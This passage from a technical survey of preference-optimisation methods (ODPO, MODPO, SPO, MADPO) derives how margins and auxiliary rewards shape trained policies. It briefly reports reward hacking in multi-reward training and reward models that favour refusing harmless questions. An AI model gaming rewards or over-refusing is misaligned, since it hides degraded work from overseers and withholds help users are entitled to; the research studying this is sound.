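The third experiment is closer to ordinary use. Annotators had graded TL;DR summaries on a seven-point scale, and Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the difference between the grades as the offset. A difference of one point gives an offset of 0, as in DPO, and the largest possible difference, six points, gives 1.8. They trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to judge its summaries of 100 test posts, sampled at five temperatures.

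ODPO had a higher average win rate against human-written summaries than DPO at every temperature, significantly so at two. Head to head, ODPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. With 100 posts, chance alone shifts each figure by about 5 points, so only the 62% stands out. The benefit is much less clear than in the other two tasks. The labels in this task came from human grades and covered a wider range of qualities, which may be why the offset helped less.

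### Margins and weights that adapt to each pair

ODPO requires a score for every response, and most preference datasets have none. Later methods estimate the strength of each preference during training or from the preference labels. Sun and colleagues' γ-PO uses a margin, γ. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (MADPO; Rho, 2025) multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. Xiao and colleagues describe several other methods, including β-DPO, ε-DPO and OPTune.

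| Method | What varies | What sets it | Added objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | β, for each batch | The policy's current implicit rewards | None |
| ε-DPO | β, for each pair | How the policy's log-ratios respond to a small change in β | None |
| OPTune | Weight of each pair | Difference in reward, from a reward model | None |
| γ-PO | Margin of each pair | The policy's current implicit rewards | None |
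| MADPO | Weight of each pair | A reward model trained on the same pairs | None |
| Factuality-aware preference learning | Margin of some pairs | Factuality labels from GPT-4o-mini | Factuality |

Only the factuality method, which Chaduvula and colleagues published in 2026, adds something that the preference labels don't already measure. The other five change how much the policy learns from each pair, so they can't make a model safer or more factual unless the annotators already rewarded safety or factuality.

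A margin that is always positive can still alter the policy that training aims for, whereas a weight that is the same whichever response wins does not, provided that the network can express the optimum. Suppose that we subtract a constant 1 inside the DPO loss. The loss is then lowest at an implicit reward difference of 2.88 when the true difference is 2, and at 4.98 when the true difference is 4. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2 in true reward, no policy can minimize the loss on all three pairs, because two differences of 2.88 put A ahead of C by 5.76 rather than 4.98. The policy has to compromise, and the result depends on which comparisons are common in the data.

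SimPO, a popular DPO variant without a reference model, has a constant margin of this kind. γ-PO instead sets a separate margin for each pair, which is larger when the policy already separates the two responses widely and smaller when it barely separates them. A penalty keeps the margins from varying too much. Sun and colleagues regard narrow gaps as a sign of ambiguous or wrong labels. They show that, for small adjustments, the method resembles label smoothing, in which the loss treats each label as possibly wrong.

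Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised Qwen 2.5 7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, but its uncorrected rate only from 33.3% to 34.3%. Mistral 7B's corrected rate rose by 6.5 points and its uncorrected rate by 7.1.

MADPO appears to do the opposite, because it learns more from close pairs. It first trains a reward model on the preference pairs. Let $h$ be the winner's reward minus the loser's according to this model. MADPO multiplies the DPO loss on the pair by

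$$\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

Here $c$ is above 1 when the two rewards are close and below 1 when they are far apart. When the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the formula no longer applies and the weight is 1.

For a close pair, the optimal implicit reward difference is $c\,h$ instead of $h$, which is the same as dividing β by $c$ for that pair alone. With $c = 4$, the maximum that Rho used in one test, and a reward model that scores one response 2 higher than the other, the weight is 1.14 if the label agrees with the reward model and 0.003 if it disagrees. MADPO therefore follows the reward model rather than simply learning more from difficult pairs. It nearly discards labels that contradict the reward model, unless they contradict it so strongly that the weight returns to 1.

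The damping of easy pairs is weaker than Rho suggests. Proposition 4.1 in the paper gives $c\,h$ as the target for every pair, but this leaves out the rule that sets the weight to 1 for strongly contradicted labels. With that rule and Bradley–Terry labels, damping lowers the target by at most log 2, about 0.69. For $h = 10$ and $c = 0.2$, the target is 9.87, not 2.

Rho's ablation fits this calculation. Rho trained Qwen 2.5 7B on TL;DR and had a language model compare its summaries with the untrained model's. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Across sampling temperatures, plain DPO scored 42% to 45%, DPO with only the damping scored 48% to 52%, and DPO with only the amplification scored 80% to 83%. In a direct comparison, the full method led the amplification-only version by 5.2 points when the model always chose the most likely token, and the two scored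 about the same at other temperatures.

Part of this gain could come from a lower effective β. Rho tried DPO with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but amplification can push the effective β for close pairs below 0.01. Running DPO with β at 0.0025 would test this explanation.

γ-PO and MADPO both report gains, although one plays down close pairs and the other plays them up. They may be less opposed than they look, since MADPO also drops many labels that are probably wrong. The difference is in how they recognise such labels. γ-PO relies on the policy in training, whose early judgements are poor, while MADPO relies on a finished reward model, which costs another training run and can pass on its own mistakes.

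## Earlier aligned models as the auxiliary reward

A developer who has already aligned a model with one objective can use it in place of a separate reward model for that objective. The log-ratio between that model and the one it started from is a reward, and it can supply the margin when a new policy learns a second objective. Zhou and colleagues did this in their safety experiment, where a harmlessness model trained with DPO worked about as well as an explicit reward model. Adding this margin has the same effect as training with a different reference model, which makes it easier to see what the policy keeps from the earlier model.

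### The margin as a change of reference

Let $\pi_1$ be the earlier model, trained from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the same β that the new policy will use. Its implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With two objectives, the auxiliary weight is $1-w_k$. Writing Δ for the winner's value minus the loser's, the MODPO logit becomes

$$\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - (1-w_k)\,\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = \frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,w_k}\,\pi_1^{\,1-w_k}}$$

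The right-hand side is an ordinary DPO logit with $\beta/w_k$ in place of $\beta$. Its reference is the geometric mixture of the original reference and the earlier model, with powers $w_k$ and $1-w_k$ respectively. The mixture's normalizing constant cancels between the two responses in a pair, as $Z(x)$ does.

At $w_k = 1$, the mixture is the original reference. As $w_k$ approaches 0, the mixture approaches $\pi_1$ and the penalty for deviating from it grows without limit, so the policy also approaches $\pi_1$.

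In the running example, answer A leads B by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 3 on harmlessness, β = 1, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. A harmlessness model gives A 5% of the time. With equal weights, the geometric mixture gives A 18% of the time. Training on the helpfulness labels with the doubled β raises this to 38%, the same figure MODPO reached earlier with an explicit harmlessness reward.

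The loss uses only the mixture's log-probabilities on the stored responses, which are weighted sums of the two models' log-probabilities, so the developer doesn't have to build the mixture as a working model. The developer does need both $\pi_1$ and the model it was trained from, so an aligned model downloaded without its starting checkpoint doesn't provide an implicit reward.

A KL penalty towards the geometric mixture also splits into two separate penalties:

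$$\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\frac{1-w_k}{w_k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1) + \text{constant}$$

MODPO with this margin therefore maximises the labelled reward while keeping the policy close to both the earlier model and the reference model. The two penalties are equally strong when the weights are equal. At $w_k = 0.2$, the penalty for moving away from the earlier model is four times as strong as the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives an exact solution to the general problem with several reference models and extends it to DPO.

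Adding reference models does not help by itself. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with mixtures of seven references. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone in plain DPO, gave more accurate predictions of the preference labels than any mixture did. They conclude that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent, while the preference pairs supply most of the training signal. But their references were general-purpose chat models, their main method used a harmonic mixture, and they measured accuracy only on the labelled preferences. Their test therefore could not show whether a mixture improved a second objective.

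### Sequential preference optimization

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPO*, put the earlier model to a slightly different use. Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO) aligns a model with one objective at a time. The first round is plain DPO on the first objective, with reward $R_1$, and produces $\pi_1$. The second round should maximise the second reward without losing much of the first:

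$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R_2] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)\le H_1,\quad \mathbb{E}[R_1]\ge H_2$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraints into the objective, each with its own multiplier. Calling the multipliers β and α gives

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R_2 + \alpha R_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)$$

This is the penalised objective of RLHF with $\pi_1$ as the reference, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_1\exp\big((\alpha R_1 + R_2)/\beta\big)$. Because $\pi_1$ is optimal for the first reward, $R_1$ equals $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this gives

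$$\pi_2^* \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_1^{\,1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_2}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for $R_2$ and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the second-round loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_1} - \alpha\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)\Big]$$

The second term is the margin. Collecting the logarithms as before gives the DPO loss with the same β and a reference policy proportional to $\pi_1^{1+\alpha}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$.

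In theory, α depends on the threshold $H_2$ and would be zero if the policy met the threshold anyway. Lou and colleagues instead fix α at 0.1 and never set a threshold, so their method optimises a weighted sum of rewards, as MODPO does, and does not guarantee any particular level of the first objective.

### Between two models or beyond the newer one

MODPO's reference lies between the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the earlier aligned model $\pi_1$, whereas SPO's lies beyond $\pi_1$. If harmlessness training made an answer less likely, the answer is even less likely under SPO's reference. SPO's objective penalizes divergence from $\pi_1$ with weight $\beta(1+\alpha)$ and rewards divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with weight $\beta\alpha$.

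The table applies this to the running example, with harmlessness trained first and helpfulness supplying the labels.

| Training on the helpfulness labels | Reference | How often the reference gives A | How often the optimal policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 50% | 88% |
| MODPO, equal weights | $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{0.5}\,\pi_1^{0.5}$ | 18% | 38% |
| Sequential DPO (SPO with α = 0) | $\pi_1$ | 5% | 27% |
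| SPO, α = 0.1 | $\pi_1^{1.1}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{0.1}$ | 4% | 21% |
| SPO, α = 1 | $\pi_1^{2}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.2% | 2% |

Sequential DPO, which runs DPO on each objective in turn without a margin, already keeps the first objective at full weight. Its optimal policy is the original reference reweighted by $\exp\big((R_1 + R_2)/\beta\big)$, and SPO's margin only raises the weight on $R_1$ from 1 to $1+\alpha$. If a model gets worse on the first objective during the second round, the cause must be something the derivation leaves out, such as one-sided labels or pairs that don't cover the responses the policy produces.

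SPO and MODPO share one family of optimal policies, because SPO is MODPO with $w_k = 1/(2+\alpha)$ and β divided by $2+\alpha$. At α = 0.1, SPO puts 48% of the weight on the newer objective and 52% on the older one, and its KL penalty is less than half as strong as it would be with the nominal β. If the new policy's β differs from the β₁ used to train $\pi_1$, the exponent on $\pi_1$ in MODPO's mixture becomes $(1-w_k)\beta_1/\beta$, which exceeds 1 when $\beta < (1-w_k)\beta_1$.

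### More than two rounds

In round $n$, SPO gives every earlier reward a multiplier of its own and subtracts all of them inside the loss. If all the multipliers equal α, the implied reward for the newest objective is

$$R_n = \beta\,\rho_n - \alpha\beta\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\alpha)^{n-1-j}\,\rho_j, \qquad \rho_j = \log\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_{j-1}}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the change that round $j$ made to the model's log-probabilities and $\pi_0$ is the original reference. The coefficients shrink for older rounds, so it looks as though older objectives fade. They don't, because each round's change in the model already includes a share of the rewards before it. The change made in round 2 contains $R_2 + \alpha R_1$, for example, so subtracting α times that change already subtracts $\alpha^2 R_1$, and the change made in round 1 needs only the remaining $\alpha - \alpha^2$.

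Adding up the changes from all rounds gives the total weight on each objective:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_n}{\pi_0} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + (n-i)\,\alpha\big)R_i + \text{a term in } x$$

After four rounds with α = 0.1, the weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, from the oldest objective to the newest. They sum to 4.6, whereas MODPO's weights always sum to 1. Each round can move the model away from the previous one, and the loss does not limit the total distance from the original model.

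Lou and colleagues tried four rounds in a toy experiment on 10,000 pairs. Each objective was to include one special token at a set position in the answer, ranging from the beginning to the end. After SPO, the four tokens appeared in 98%, 78%, 65% and 83% of answers, in order of training, and half the answers contained all four. After sequential DPO, the last token appeared in almost every answer, the first in 11%, and the other two hardly ever.

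### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

The main experiments use PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a dataset of about 27,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using β = 0.1 and two epochs per objective. They also made a harder version of the data. In the 19% of pairs where one answer was harmless and the other harmful, they replaced the harmless one with a fixed refusal and labelled it less helpful.

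GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers on two sets of test prompts per objective. The table gives SPO's win rates against sequential DPO, so figures above 50% favour adding the margin.

| Model and data | Training order | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, modified data | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 81.5%, 78.0% | 41.9%, 40.5% |
| 13B, modified data | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 81.5%, 81.5% | 57.5%, 54.3% |
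| 7B, original data | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 53.1%, 56.3% | 76.9%, 76.2% |

In every row, the larger gain is on the objective trained first, as the formula predicts. In the first row, that objective is helpfulness, and SPO's margin made the 7B model more helpful but less harmless. A developer who cared most about safety would have preferred the model trained without the margin. Raising α from 0 to 0.7 likewise increased helpfulness rewards and reduced harmlessness rewards.

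With the original data, SPO won on both objectives. The training order changed along with the data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the original labels conflict less, which leaves more room to improve both objectives.

The 13B model also won on both, though its lead on harmlessness may have little to do with safety. The harmlessness score averages ratings for understanding the user's intent, language quality and safety. Lou and colleagues report that the 13B model trained with sequential DPO gave extremely simple but harmless answers, which would lose points on the first two ratings. The judge's helpfulness ratings are less reliable, agreeing with human annotators on 64% of pairs compared with 99.5% for safety.

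An increase in weight from 1 to 1.1 seems too small to produce win rates near 80%. A likely explanation is that the repeated refusal lost on helpfulness in about 5,000 pairs, so the first round probably made it extremely unlikely. If the implicit rewards of the two answers differ by 20, the margin at α = 0.1 is −2, and the pair starts the second round with a gradient weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5. The margin thus slows learning specifically from the pairs that teach the model to refuse. When Lou and colleagues extended the harmlessness round to five epochs, the 7B model trained with sequential DPO began refusing many harmless questions, while the one trained with SPO did not.

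Forgetting doesn't fully explain why sequential DPO did poorly. At 7B, a model trained with DPO on harmlessness alone lost to SPO on 65% and 69% of helpfulness prompts. Sequential DPO lost on about 80%, even though it had first been trained on helpfulness. Its second round of training must have reduced helpfulness by more than the first had raised it, and stopping that round earlier might have made a stronger baseline. SPO also beat *Safe RLHF*'s method on both objectives at both model sizes, but it was not compared with MODPO.

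### Sequential training without a margin

A margin's potential benefit depends on how much the model would forget without it. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sequential DPO and measured its implicit reward differences on held-out pairs after each round. On HH, training on harmlessness second cut the average helpfulness difference by 69%, while training on helpfulness second cut the harmlessness difference by 24%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the first objective's difference grew during the second round in both orders.

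This does not contradict Lou and colleagues' ablation, because their refusals added conflict to the data and they evaluated generated answers. A policy can separate the dataset's preferred and rejected answers more clearly while generating worse answers itself.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second round's gradients were nearly orthogonal to those of the first objective, even where the model forgot. They suspect that forgetting comes more from gradual parameter drift than from direct conflict between the objectives, although they measured only the small adapter weights they trained. If they are right, SPO's margin addresses only part of the problem, because it weakens updates only on pairs in the second dataset where the objectives disagree. In HH, fewer than 1% of prompts appear in both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data, so the margin would do little to protect answers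 to first-round prompts.

### An adapted SPO with fifteen objectives

The worst published results for SPO come from an adapted version used as a baseline in *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). STAGE is a reinforcement learning method that adds objectives one by one and keeps the earlier ones in the reward. Tong, Zhang and colleagues ran the adapted SPO through 15 rounds and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks.

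| Model | Before training | Adapted SPO | Adapted SPO, reversed order | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.8 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 52.4 | 23.1 | 14.8 | 62.9 |

We can learn little about SPO's margin from these figures, because the adaptation may not contain it. Tong and colleagues describe a loss that has a KL constraint and uses the previous round's model as the anchor, but they mention no term for the rewards of earlier rounds. SPO also requires pairs labelled for the objective of the round. Tong and colleagues had no separate data for each objective and instead divided their prompts by source, such as olympiad mathematics or counselling, and let each subset stand for one objective.

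The adapted SPO also scored 4% on a spam test, far below guessing, where the untrained Qwen model scored 51%. The model had probably stopped giving answers that the scorer could match to a label, which is a more basic failure than forgetting. Tong and colleagues take the collapse as support for keeping earlier objectives active, but the term their description omits has the same purpose. All their results come from single runs.

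### How the first model's errors carry over

The derivations assume that $\pi_1$ is optimal for the first objective, but a real model's log-ratio also contains errors, such as a preference for long answers learned from the labels. If $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $R_1 + e$, where $e$ is the error, the second round uses only their sum, so $e$ gets the same weight as $R_1$.

In MODPO, the first model's error has weight $1-w_k$, which never exceeds 1. In sequential DPO the weight is 1. In SPO it is $1+\alpha$, because the error enters through both the reference and the margin, and it grows to $1+(n-1)\alpha$ over $n$ rounds. Raising $\alpha$ to protect the first objective therefore amplifies the first model's mistakes in the same proportion. As with any margin, the second set of labels can't correct them.

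Training for too long on one-sided labels in the first round has a similar effect, because the inflated implicit reward acts like a larger α. The gap also varies greatly between objectives. After one round on PKU-SafeRLHF, Bhandari and colleagues measured an average gap of 14.1 for harmlessness and 0.6 for helpfulness. At α = 0.1, these would give average margins of about 1.4 and 0.06 on pairs where the objectives agree, so the same setting could protect one objective strongly and the other hardly at all.

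A model's implicit reward may also be less accurate on responses unlike its training data. Both PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails have two labels for every pair, so the earlier model had already trained on the responses it later scored. A developer with a separate dataset for each objective would have to rely on the earlier model's scores for responses it had not trained on, but could first check those scores by labelling a sample of the new pairs for the old objective.

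## What a badly scaled or biased auxiliary reward does

Any auxiliary reward can pass its errors on to the policy, as an earlier aligned model does. We call a reward miscalibrated if the differences between its scores are wrong in size or direction relative to the true objective. Errors that leave these differences unchanged are harmless. Other errors act like a change in the weights, or favour certain kinds of answers for no good reason.

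### How errors reach the policy

With unlimited labels and a flexible enough network, MODPO's policy is optimal for the labelled reward plus whatever the auxiliary model outputs, each multiplied by its weight. Take one auxiliary objective with true reward $r_a$ and weight $1-w_k$, and write the learned reward as

$$r_\phi(x,y) = c\,r_a(x,y) + b(x,y) + f(x)$$

Here $c$ is an error of scale, $b$ is a bias that depends on the response, and $f$ is an error that depends only on the prompt. With Δ for answer A's value minus answer B's, the optimal log-odds are

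$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{w_k\,\Delta r_k + (1-w_k)\,(c\,\Delta r_a + \Delta b)}{\beta}$$

The prompt-only error $f$ cancels, as such terms do in DPO. A harmlessness model can therefore score answers about a whole topic, such as chemistry, too low without affecting the loss, as long as the error is the same for both answers. But a scale that varies with the prompt does not cancel, so if the model's scores are spread twice as widely on medical questions, harmlessness gets twice as much weight there as elsewhere.

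### Scale errors as hidden weights

If the auxiliary reward is mis-scaled by a factor of $c$, the two objectives get weights of $w_k$ and $c(1-w_k)$. Dividing both by their sum, $s = w_k + c(1-w_k)$, makes the weights add up to one again and changes the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/s$. The developer therefore gets the optimal policy for a different trade-off and penalty than the ones they chose.

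In the running example, A leads B by 2 on helpfulness and trails it by 3 on harmlessness. β is 1, both weights are 0.5, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. The table shows the effect of making the harmlessness model's scores too small or too large.

| Scale $c$ of the harmlessness reward | Actual weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Actual β | How often the policy gives A | Nominal helpfulness weight at which A and B tie |
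|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.33 | 56% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 38% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67 | 12% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.18 | about once in 1.2 million times | 0.94 |

Doubling the harmlessness reward cuts the probability of A from 38% to 12%. Halving the reward raises the probability to 56%, so the policy usually gives the more harmful answer. At $c = 10$, sweeping the helpfulness weight in steps of 0.2 would be nearly useless, because the probability of A would jump from 1% at a weight of 0.8 to 88% at 1.

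A reversed sign is worse than any positive scale. The public harmlessness model for BeaverTails is a cost model, in which higher scores mean more harm, so Zhou and colleagues negate its scores. If a developer forgot to do this, $c$ would be $-1$ and the policy would give A 92% of the time, compared with 88% for plain DPO on the helpfulness labels with no safety term.

With a positive $c$, the policy is still optimal for some weighting of the true rewards and some penalty, so the error moves it to another point on the Pareto front of the two rewards and the KL divergence. Comparing whole fronts will hardly reveal the error, but a developer who trains one model at one chosen weight will get a different trade-off from the one they intended.

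No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction by deliberately rescaling MODPO's auxiliary reward. The test would be easy to run in the synthetic BeaverTails setting, where the true rewards are known. One would double the margin, train at equal weights, and check whether the policy matches one trained with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and β reduced by a third.

The match may be imperfect because real training stops well short of the optimum. The gradient on a pair can't exceed a fixed limit, however large the margin, so an exaggerated margin keeps the gradient near that limit for the whole run instead of causing one enormous step. Part of the scale error's effect would therefore appear only in longer runs.

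### Biases towards kinds of answer

If an auxiliary reward model's bias differs between two responses, their log-odds shift by that difference times the objective's weight, divided by β. In the example, if B is a refusal and the harmlessness model overrates refusals by 1, the log-odds of A fall by 0.5, and the policy produces A 27% of the time instead of 38%.

At the smaller values of β that developers often use, even a slight bias can change which answers the policy favors. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, a bonus of 0.2 for answers that carry a disclaimer shifts the log-odds by 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1. If two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, the policy then gives the one with the disclaimer 73% of the times it gives either of the two. Real differences in reward are divided by the same β, so a small bias matters most between answers that are otherwise about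 equal, as most answers to an ordinary question may be.

Changing the weights can't remove a bias in an auxiliary reward. If a harmlessness reward favors disclaimers, for example, lowering its weight shrinks the bonus for disclaimers and the penalty for dangerous advice in the same proportion. The helpfulness labels can't correct the bias either.

### Why the scales rarely match

The scale of a Bradley–Terry reward model depends on how noisy its labels are. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example with a temperature, a number that divides the reward difference inside the logistic function. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward difference, so annotators who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time. A reward model trained on the noisier labels would learn differences half as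 large.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a multiplier in the same place to simulate annotators of different quality. Zero gives random labels and infinity gives perfect ones. The labels determine only the product of this multiplier and the reward difference. Weights also have this problem. According to *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), multiplying all the weights and the temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so one has to fix their scale by convention, for instance by making the weights sum to one.

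In MODPO, annotator noise can affect both objectives. If the harmlessness annotators are careless enough to halve their reward differences, the policy gives A more often, 56% of the time. Equally careless helpfulness annotators lower that to 27%, as in the earlier example. If both groups are equally careless, the errors in the weights cancel and the only effect is to double β, so the policy gives A 44% of the time.

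Even when annotators are careful, the scale of the reward reflects how much they agree, not how much the difference matters. Nearly all of them may agree that a polite answer is less harmful than a slightly rude one, which gives a large reward difference. They may split over two pieces of medical advice, which gives a small difference even if one of the two could kill somebody. So a weight of 0.5 on such a reward doesn't mean that the developer cares equally about helpfulness and harm.

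Another problem with implicit rewards is that their scale grows with training. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) measured the gap that DPO opens between preferred and rejected responses on mathematics and coding tasks. On the MATH benchmark, the gap reached 465 with clean labels and 44 with 10% label noise. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, it fell from 257 to 41. If a harmlessness model supplied the auxiliary reward, a similar difference in label noise could change that reward's effective weight several times over.

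The same experiments included IPO, a variant of DPO whose loss keeps the gap bounded. Its gap stayed below 10 on every task, with or without noise. But the gap was 0.4 on MATH and 8.5 on GSM8K, so bounding it does not put different tasks on the same scale.

Classifiers have whatever scale their designer picks, such as the +1 and −1 per segment in the question-answering experiment. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) explains that when a developer adds 0/1 checklist scores to a reward model's continuous output, the component with the wider numerical range dominates the total, and the other hardly affects training, though it may be critical. MODPO's published code has no safeguard against this.

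### A measured mismatch

In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) measured how far a reward's nominal and actual influence can differ. They used DPO to train three small adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. While the system writes an answer, it proposes seven candidates for the next step, scores them with the adapters' implicit rewards, and uses a weighted sum of the scores in choosing one. This method doesn't train a policy on a margin, but the sum has the same form as MODPO's.

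They prove that each objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. Among the candidates, the standard deviation was typically 0.0050 for harmlessness scores, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, harmlessness therefore has 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%.

The full system first divides each adapter's scores by their standard deviation. When Karmakar and colleagues switched this off, the honesty of the answers, as rated by a language model, fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and their quality from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety stayed about the same. This order, with honesty falling most and safety least, is what we would expect from the unequal spreads of the adapters' scores. However, they switched off normalisation everywhere, including between the adapters' scores and another part of the selection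 rule, so the unequal spreads may not explain all of the loss.

Normalisation also did little to make the weights control the outcome. Across seven weight vectors, the correlation between the requested weight and the measured outcome was 0.21 with normalisation, which was not statistically significant, and about zero without it. Putting all the weight on honesty gave less honest answers than two of the mixtures did.

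### Stored pairs and fresh samples

Multi-objective RLHF with the same miscalibrated rewards has the same wrong optimum as MODPO. But MODPO is affected only by the auxiliary model's errors on stored responses, while RLHF is affected by its errors on the responses the policy generates.

Optimising a policy against a reward model makes the answers that the model overrates more probable. Suppose that the harmlessness model's errors vary randomly from one answer to the next, are normally distributed with standard deviation $\varsigma$, and are unrelated to the true rewards. The errors average zero on the reference model's answers and $(1-w_k)\,\varsigma^2/\beta$ on the optimal policy's answers. With $w_k = 0.5$, $\varsigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's answers are overrated by 1.25 on average, or two and a half standard deviations.

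RLHF can find answers that the reward model overrates by sampling them, scoring them and reinforcing the ones that score well. MODPO trains only on stored pairs, so an answer that appears in no pair has no direct influence on training, however much the reward model overrates it. But if the reward model consistently overrates disclaimers in the stored pairs, the policy will probably learn to write disclaimers everywhere.

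Reinforcement learning on several rewards has problems besides a wrong optimum. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that the reward with the highest variance dominates GRPO's updates, which makes reward hacking more likely, where a policy raises its score without doing the task better. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run in which the weighted sum of rewards rose while answer accuracy fell, because the policy had concentrated on the easy rewards for format and length. The paper attributes this to the fixed weighted sum itself and finds that it can happen even when each reward is meaningful.

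MODPO should suffer less from this, because its loss gives every stored pair its own target and training doesn't depend on the policy generating good answers by chance. But unlike RLHF, MODPO doesn't score the answers the policy generates during training. Such scoring might have caught the answer in the safety experiment that began with a refusal to explain how to sell drugs and then gave the explanation.

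A developer can recover part of this safeguard after training by sampling answers from the policy, scoring them with the auxiliary model and having people label some of them. If the auxiliary model is much less accurate on these answers than on the stored ones, the policy is producing answers outside the range where the margin is useful.

### How accurate are the reward models?

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on HH: a third on only the helpfulness data, a third on only the harmlessness data and a third on both. They built the models on two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and tested them on standard benchmarks that require a reward model to pick the best response.

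The specialised models did well on their own objective and often very badly on the other. The table shows their accuracy on XSTest, which mixes dangerous questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 99% | 6% |
| Helpfulness only | 12% | 91% |
| Both | 86% | 64% |

The harmlessness models had evidently learned to favour refusals, whether or not the question was dangerous. This bias depends on the response, so using such a model's reward as a margin would train a policy to refuse harmless questions, even if the reward were perfectly scaled.

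Training one model on both objectives is not an easy solution. Tanwar and Atanasova looked at the test items that at least one specialised model had ranked correctly. The mixed models ranked only 57% of these correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These results are slightly less bad than they seem, because when two specialised models rank a pair in opposite ways, one of them must be right, so for such pairs this measure is just the mixed model's accuracy.

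The mixed models' scores were squeezed towards zero even where their ranking was correct. This matters more for a margin, because such a model would have too small a scale as an auxiliary reward. The study also found that about half of the neurons most active for one objective were among the most active for the other. Disabling these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 10 points, while disabling the neurons specific to harmlessness lowered it by about 1 point. These results support MODPO's practice of keeping a separate reward for each objective, although the study trained no policies and larger reward models may behave differently.

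Accuracy doesn't measure the scale of a reward model's scores. Doubling them all leaves the model's rankings and benchmark result unchanged but moves A from 38% to 12%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) measured calibration directly by grouping a reward model's predictions by confidence and comparing the average predicted probability in each group with how often the predicted response was the best. On RewardBench 2, where the model chooses among four responses, better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for keeping to the topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The paper did not study how poor calibration affects the policies trained on such models, leaving that to future work.

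### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar wording

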